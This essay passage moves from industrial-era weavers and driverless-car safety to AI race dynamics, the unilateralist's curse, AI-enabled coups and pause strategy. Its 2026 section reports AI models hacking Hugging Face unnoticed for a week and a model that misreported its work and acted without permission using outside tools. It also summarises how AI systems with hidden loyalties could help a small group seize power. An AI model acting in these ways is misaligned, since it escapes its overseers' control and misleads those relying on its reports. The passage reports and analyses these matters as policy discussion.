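Averages also obscure what happened to the handloom weavers, who at first did well out of the transition. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which raised demand for weavers, and many thousands joined the trade. The historian Eric Hobsbawm puts the average weekly wage of a weaver in Bolton at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 in 1815 and five and a half around 1830.

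The power loom caused only part of that fall. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, too few to explain the early losses, which came mostly from overcrowding in the trade. By 1833 it had about 100,000. More than 200,000 people still wove cotton by hand in the 1820s, but fewer than 50,000 did by 1850.

In 1808, the House of Commons refused to set a minimum wage for weavers. The next year it voted £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, who had invented a power loom.

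Parliament could have afforded to help the handloom weavers. In 1833, it agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation for the abolition of slavery in most of the empire. Paying 200,000 weavers five shillings a week would have cost £2.6 million a year, so the same sum would have lasted more than seven years. An open-ended subsidy might have drawn young people into a declining trade, but Parliament could have limited it to existing weavers. Cheap cloth benefited almost everyone, but once the power looms were running, the weavers' poverty did not make it cheaper.

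Parliament eventually protected some factory workers. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors. An 1847 act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day.

Opponents said laws shortening the working day would ruin the cotton industry. The economist Nassau Senior calculated in 1837 that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of an eleven-and-a-half-hour day, so shortening the day by an hour would eliminate that profit. But he treated most of the mill's costs as fixed, although a mill that ran for fewer hours would use less cotton.

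The predicted ruin didn't come. In Allen's figures, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year from 1800 to 1830 and by 1.12% a year from 1830 to 1860, when the main acts took effect. This doesn't prove that the acts did no economic harm, since railways and better steam engines arrived in the same decades and growth might have been faster without the acts. The acts also covered few industries at first, and inspectors struggled to enforce them. The economist Clark Nardinelli has argued that new machinery and rising incomes were already reducing child labour in textile mills. If so, the acts slowed industry very little partly because they changed less than reformers hoped. Either way, Britain could industrialise without employing eight-year-olds in its mills.

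### Automated driving

Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, asked whether regulators should allow driverless cars as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers or wait until they were nearly perfect.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user chooses how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly they spread and how much people drive. Because the model doesn't predict these inputs, Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 different combinations.

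RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year in which they do 80% of driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first cars would save very few of these lives. If they did a tenth of all driving and had 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would prevent 1% of deaths, or about 370 a year. The early launch saves far more lives mainly because it gives the cars 20 more years to spread, and because Kalra and Groves assume the cars improve with driving. An early launch saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

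In Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), an official at the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" and noted that nobody had agreed on how to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Kalra herself warned that the backlash from one bad crash could stop the whole industry. She thought the right time to launch was probably between the two extremes. Her husband ran a company that developed driverless vehicles, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.

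A self-driving car that is only 10% safer also raises an ethical problem, because it will kill some people whom a human driver would not have killed. If it lowers everyone's risk, each person still has reason to accept it beforehand. But it could lower the average risk while raising the risk to one group.

Four months after RAND published the study, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) calls hers the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) reported that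 Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to prevent this kind of accident, but she was looking down. Bus & Motorcoach News reported that the NTSB spread the blame among her, Uber, the regulators and Herzberg. Nobody had shown that Uber's car was even slightly safer than a human driver, so RAND's argument for early launch didn't cover it. Uber could also have found the flaw in its software without a crash, by having someone push a dummy across a test track. It later told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

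The best evidence on how driverless cars perform now comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In September, as Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported, the company converted its safety statistics into numbers of avoided crashes for the first time. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, it counted:

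- 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a fall of 82%;
- 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a fall of 95%;
- 87 fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, a fall of 93%.

These are the company's own calculations, though its methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, made a separate comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

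Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers cities that get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. And 271 million miles is too short a distance to judge deaths separately, because at the national rate human drivers would have killed only about three people over that distance.

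The data also count against part of RAND's argument. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that driverless cars could improve quickly without being in widespread use. Yet Waymo's cars became much safer than human drivers, at least on the streets they serve, after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year. But now that such cars exist, keeping them off suitable roads until they are perfect would lead to more deaths, which was RAND's main point. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association made a similar complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026), criticising people for expecting driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

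Early deployment is easier to defend with driverless cars than in most other transitions. The benefit comes within a few years, and researchers can measure it by counting crashes. The pedestrians whom the cars endanger are also among the people they protect, although taxi drivers may lose their work. Regulators can also reverse the decision to allow the cars. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo has had several recalls too, according to CBT News. Suspensions and recalls can't undo a death like Herzberg's, but they limit how many people the same fault can kill.

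Outsiders can't work out how often a company's driverless cars crash without knowing how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes that figure voluntarily, but IIHS says other companies don't, so a city that allows their cars on its streets is taking their safety largely on trust.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Great Leap Forward | British industrialisation | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
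| **Measurable benefit** | No, because officials falsified harvests | Poorly at the time, and historians still disagree | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths alone |
| **Near** | Promised within years, but never came from the Leap | About two generations for the average wage | A few years, in the cities served |
| **Shared by those at risk** | No, peasants starved while the state exported grain | Few weavers gained, though their grandchildren did | Mostly, since pedestrians are safer too |
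| **Reversible** | The policy was, but only after millions of deaths | Hardly, once the old trades had gone | Yes, except for the people killed |

The table is easier to fill in now than it would have been beforehand. In 1958, an official in Beijing could have cited the harvest figures as evidence that the Great Leap Forward's benefits were measurable and near, but he had no figures from anyone who could safely contradict him. The four features are therefore useful only if people outside the project can check them.

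The famine refutes the idea that hardship on the way to abundance is always worthwhile, and Waymo's record refutes the idea that nobody should use a new technology until it is perfect. But three cases can't establish that transitions with these four features go well and others go badly. All three are here because they differ so clearly, and someone who chose smallpox vaccination, leaded petrol and nuclear power might have listed different features.

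The features also tend to occur together. Driverless cars have nearly all of them and the Great Leap Forward had none, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered. The political system may explain more than any of these features. Mao could dismiss a minister for criticising him, while Waymo has to answer to regulators, courts and newspapers. To separate these influences, historians would need many more cases, including dictatorships that introduced reversible technologies and democracies that took irreversible steps.

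Historians can study only the transitions that left people alive to study them. The absence of human extinction from the record is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low, however many transitions the record includes.

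## How a promised prize affects racing, power and the chance to stop

Waymo could spend years testing its cars because a rival that launched first would win only some customers. Developers of superintelligence may believe that whoever builds it first will win almost everything. That belief gives each of them a reason to hurry, even if they would all prefer that everyone went slowly.

### A race between developers

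*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

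A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and μ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its level to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But the cut also makes the half of races it would have won anyway slightly more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut, and they keep cutting until the two are equal, at *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

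This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. But both would do better if they agreed to take full precautions, which would raise each team's chance of building a successful AI from 25% to 50%.

With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level is μ/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

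| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, but it can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and the best of five is rarely weak.

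Surprisingly, a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. This applies only to knowledge of capabilities. Companies that could check each other's precautions might find it easier to keep an agreement.

The formulas depend on how much of the prize a team loses if another team wins, but not on the size of the prize. If a cancer cure would reach everyone no matter who found it, the promise of one gives developers little reason to cut corners. The promise becomes dangerous when they expect the winner to keep most of the benefits or to rule everyone else. Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity implies an enmity below 1 even towards Hitler, meaning that losing to him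 would be less bad than extinction.

But in the model every team has to race, while in reality a larger promised prize would probably attract more teams and more money. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. This isn't always true, because customers don't want an AI that lies to them, so making it honest can also be part of making a product they want.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Keeping this promise would reduce the number of teams and their enmity, but only if OpenAI recognised a rival as careful enough.

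### The most optimistic developer acts

Even developers who care only about the common good may launch too soon, because the most optimistic of them can launch without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it was Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought that a few "could do little harm", who did so in 1859. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

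Suppose a launch has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the launch worthwhile. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten. None of them is selfish, and on average their estimates are right.

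Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could discuss the evidence, defer to the group, or ask what they would believe if they knew everyone else was more pessimistic. In one example, where a launch is as likely to be good as bad, each of four developers should launch only if they estimate its value at 1 or more, rather than at anything above 0.

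These numbers hold only if the developers' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so if one misjudges a danger, the others may well misjudge it too. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also mean that a vote among the developers won't correct the mistake.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle. Whistle-blowers and dissidents act against their group's judgement, and many turn out to be right. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything. But a whistle-blower who is wrong doesn't kill everyone, so the record is weak evidence about launches that could.

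The same reasoning works in reverse when any party can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. The most pessimistic party then decides, and good proposals fail. If every country could veto superintelligence, the launch would probably come later than most of them thought best. A voluntary pause has the opposite problem, because it needs every developer to join and a single optimist can make it fail by refusing.

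### Power for whoever arrives first

Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help, but AI systems that did their work might not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. The group could replace staff with AI systems loyal to it, hide such loyalties in systems that other people use, or keep the most powerful systems for itself.

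A small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If automated research then cuts the leader's doubling time to one month, its capability doubles six times before the rival automates its own research, making it 64 times as capable as the rival at that point. Theft, copying and chip shortages could narrow the gap, so nobody can be sure the leader will stay ahead, but developers who expect it to will still have a reason to race.

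Concentrated power makes lock-in more likely. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years his successors were dismantling the communes. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent successors from correcting a ruler's mistakes in this way. A ruler could write down a set of values in great detail, store many copies and have AI systems enforce them long after the ruler's death. They think such an institution could be stable for millions of years. That is very speculative, but even a few centuries under a mistaken ideal would be bad for the people living through them. If a good future is as easy to miss as Forethought argued in *No Easy Eutopia*, the chance to correct mistakes may be worth more than reaching a technological utopia sooner.

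The danger of concentrated power also complicates the advice to merge teams. A single merged project has nobody to race, but it has no rival to restrain it if its leaders misuse what they build. A project that answered to many governments might avoid both problems, but those governments would have to trust each other before they knew who would otherwise have won the race.

### How a pause can backfire

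In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Development could continue out of sight, with work moving to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. Parties to a treaty could cheat or accuse each other of cheating. If the pause exempted national security, AI development would move from companies to the military, with less public oversight, more emphasis on weapons and a greater risk of a coup.

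Enforcement strict enough to prevent all this is also dangerous, because governments would need a powerful system of control and might use it for other purposes. A brief moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

Ending the pause could be dangerous too. Suppose companies stop training stronger models for five years, but the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year. When the pause ends, they can use 32 times as much computing power for the same money. Capabilities might jump in months instead of rising over five years, without giving people a chance to get used to the systems in between. In the extreme case, ordinary computers could run dangerous models by then, and no government could control them.

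The list also covers the effects of campaigning for a pause. If campaigners succeed too early, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that matters. If they fail and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to warnings. A campaign could also radicalise some supporters or push AI companies to play down the risks. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to a pause.

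He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and some of them conflict. A pause can hardly be both too weak to stop secret projects and strict enough to create a police state in the same country, though a badly designed one could have some of each fault. Governments could reduce many of these risks by refusing a military exemption, limiting chips as well as training, and raising the limits in stages instead of removing them all at once. The hardest problem is secret work by a country that doesn't want to take part, and better design does little to prevent that.

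### Whether careful developers have to stay in front

That problem leads to a common argument for speed among people who fear superintelligence. They argue that if somebody will build it anyway, the most careful developer should be ahead, because a leader can slow down at the end without being overtaken.

The race model supports part of this. If every developer knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead takes a 40% risk. The lead reduces the danger because the leader uses it to take precautions, so a developer that always used its lead to get further ahead would make nobody safer.

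It is also hard to know which developer is the careful one. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five have the same excuse for hurrying.

Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" strategy has the same weakness, because developers would have to stop when the prize was closest. In one scenario described earlier, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If a company six months ahead of its rivals paused that long by itself, it would lose the lead that was supposed to make the pause possible.

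### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitments to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. This is some evidence on whether developers can go fast and then stop, because it shows that a company can withdraw a promise to stop as the prize gets nearer. Anthropic might still pause, but nobody can hold it to the old promise.

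In July, OpenAI briefly suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, according to its report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

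In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and noted that the company's written policy had committed it to pausing at this level of risk.

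OpenAI did this while its main rival, Anthropic, carried on and both companies were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's example counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone.

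But two weeks is about 3% of 1.3 years. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). If that description is right, OpenAI had reached the stage at which Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good, but delayed the release by only weeks.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

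The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that bad test results can stop the release of a model that is otherwise more capable, even weeks before launch. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling it. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a bad product. It would be harder to cancel a model that customers loved but that had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI also cancelled only the release, and kept working on models it expected to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

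In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The main reason for thinking the models safe will disappear as they improve, so a company that relied on such reports to decide when to stop could stop too late.

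On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't establish how many employees hold either view or whether they are right, but it does suggest that stopping a release is very different from stopping development.

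Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also give a company exclusive access to the strongest systems, which is one of the routes to power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

None of these companies has yet made a long, expensive pause while its rivals continued. Their leaders seem to think joint action is needed. Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace in September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and OpenAI has said it will push for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. In the race model, teams get out of the equilibrium through this kind of agreement.

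### Accepting harm for the sake of safety

People who want to prevent a catastrophe can also talk themselves into accepting harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher and therefore fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures could work the same way. If AI is bound to fail eventually, and preventing small failures only means that the first failure involves a more powerful system, safety work makes things worse.

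They present this as a puzzle and consider several ways out. One is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, while damage requires no precision. Another is that the first failure may not be the only one that matters. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first attack will be on the town, but of course one should still save the village.

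They reply that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself, so the answer depends on whether an early failure works as a warning. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one a million. Without safety work, the early failure happens, and so does the later one unless the early failure makes people stop. With safety work, the early failure doesn't happen and the later one has a 50% chance, for 500,000 expected deaths. Refusing to do safety work is then better only if the early failure has more than a 51% chance of making people stop.

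The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that an accident wouldn't stop AI development. OpenAI added monitoring, isolated its tests better and paused some training, then released a more capable model within weeks. But nobody died, and an accident that killed 10,000 people would surely have a much larger effect.

In a related paper, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest letting accidents happen and using them to win a ban on dangerous AI research. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no warning.

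Sterri and Skjelbred themselves propose using mass unemployment. If AI destroyed jobs fast enough, angry workers in many countries might force their governments to ban the most advanced research. Speed matters because people who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves, and governments can placate them with small concessions. So Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that campaigners might, for a while, support faster automation and oppose policies that would soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

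They acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise tensions between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Workers might also demand a ban on safety research. The plan could fail if people found out about it, since few workers would join a movement that had helped put them out of work.

Sterri and Skjelbred defend the plan partly by arguing that people normally accept automation, which harms some workers but makes almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence doesn't fit a plan to stop the technology before it delivers most of those gains. The plan also depends on the workers suffering, which is why it includes opposing income support. The doctrine of double effect therefore counts against it more than against ordinary automation.

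The suffering may not be needed either. Nearly two thirds of American adults already supported an immediate pause on superintelligence in 2025, before most of them had lost anything to AI. Sterri and Skjelbred could answer that this support hasn't produced a ban, and that people fight harder over their own jobs than over a distant risk. But campaigners can try many other ways to turn that support into law before they argue against helping the unemployed.
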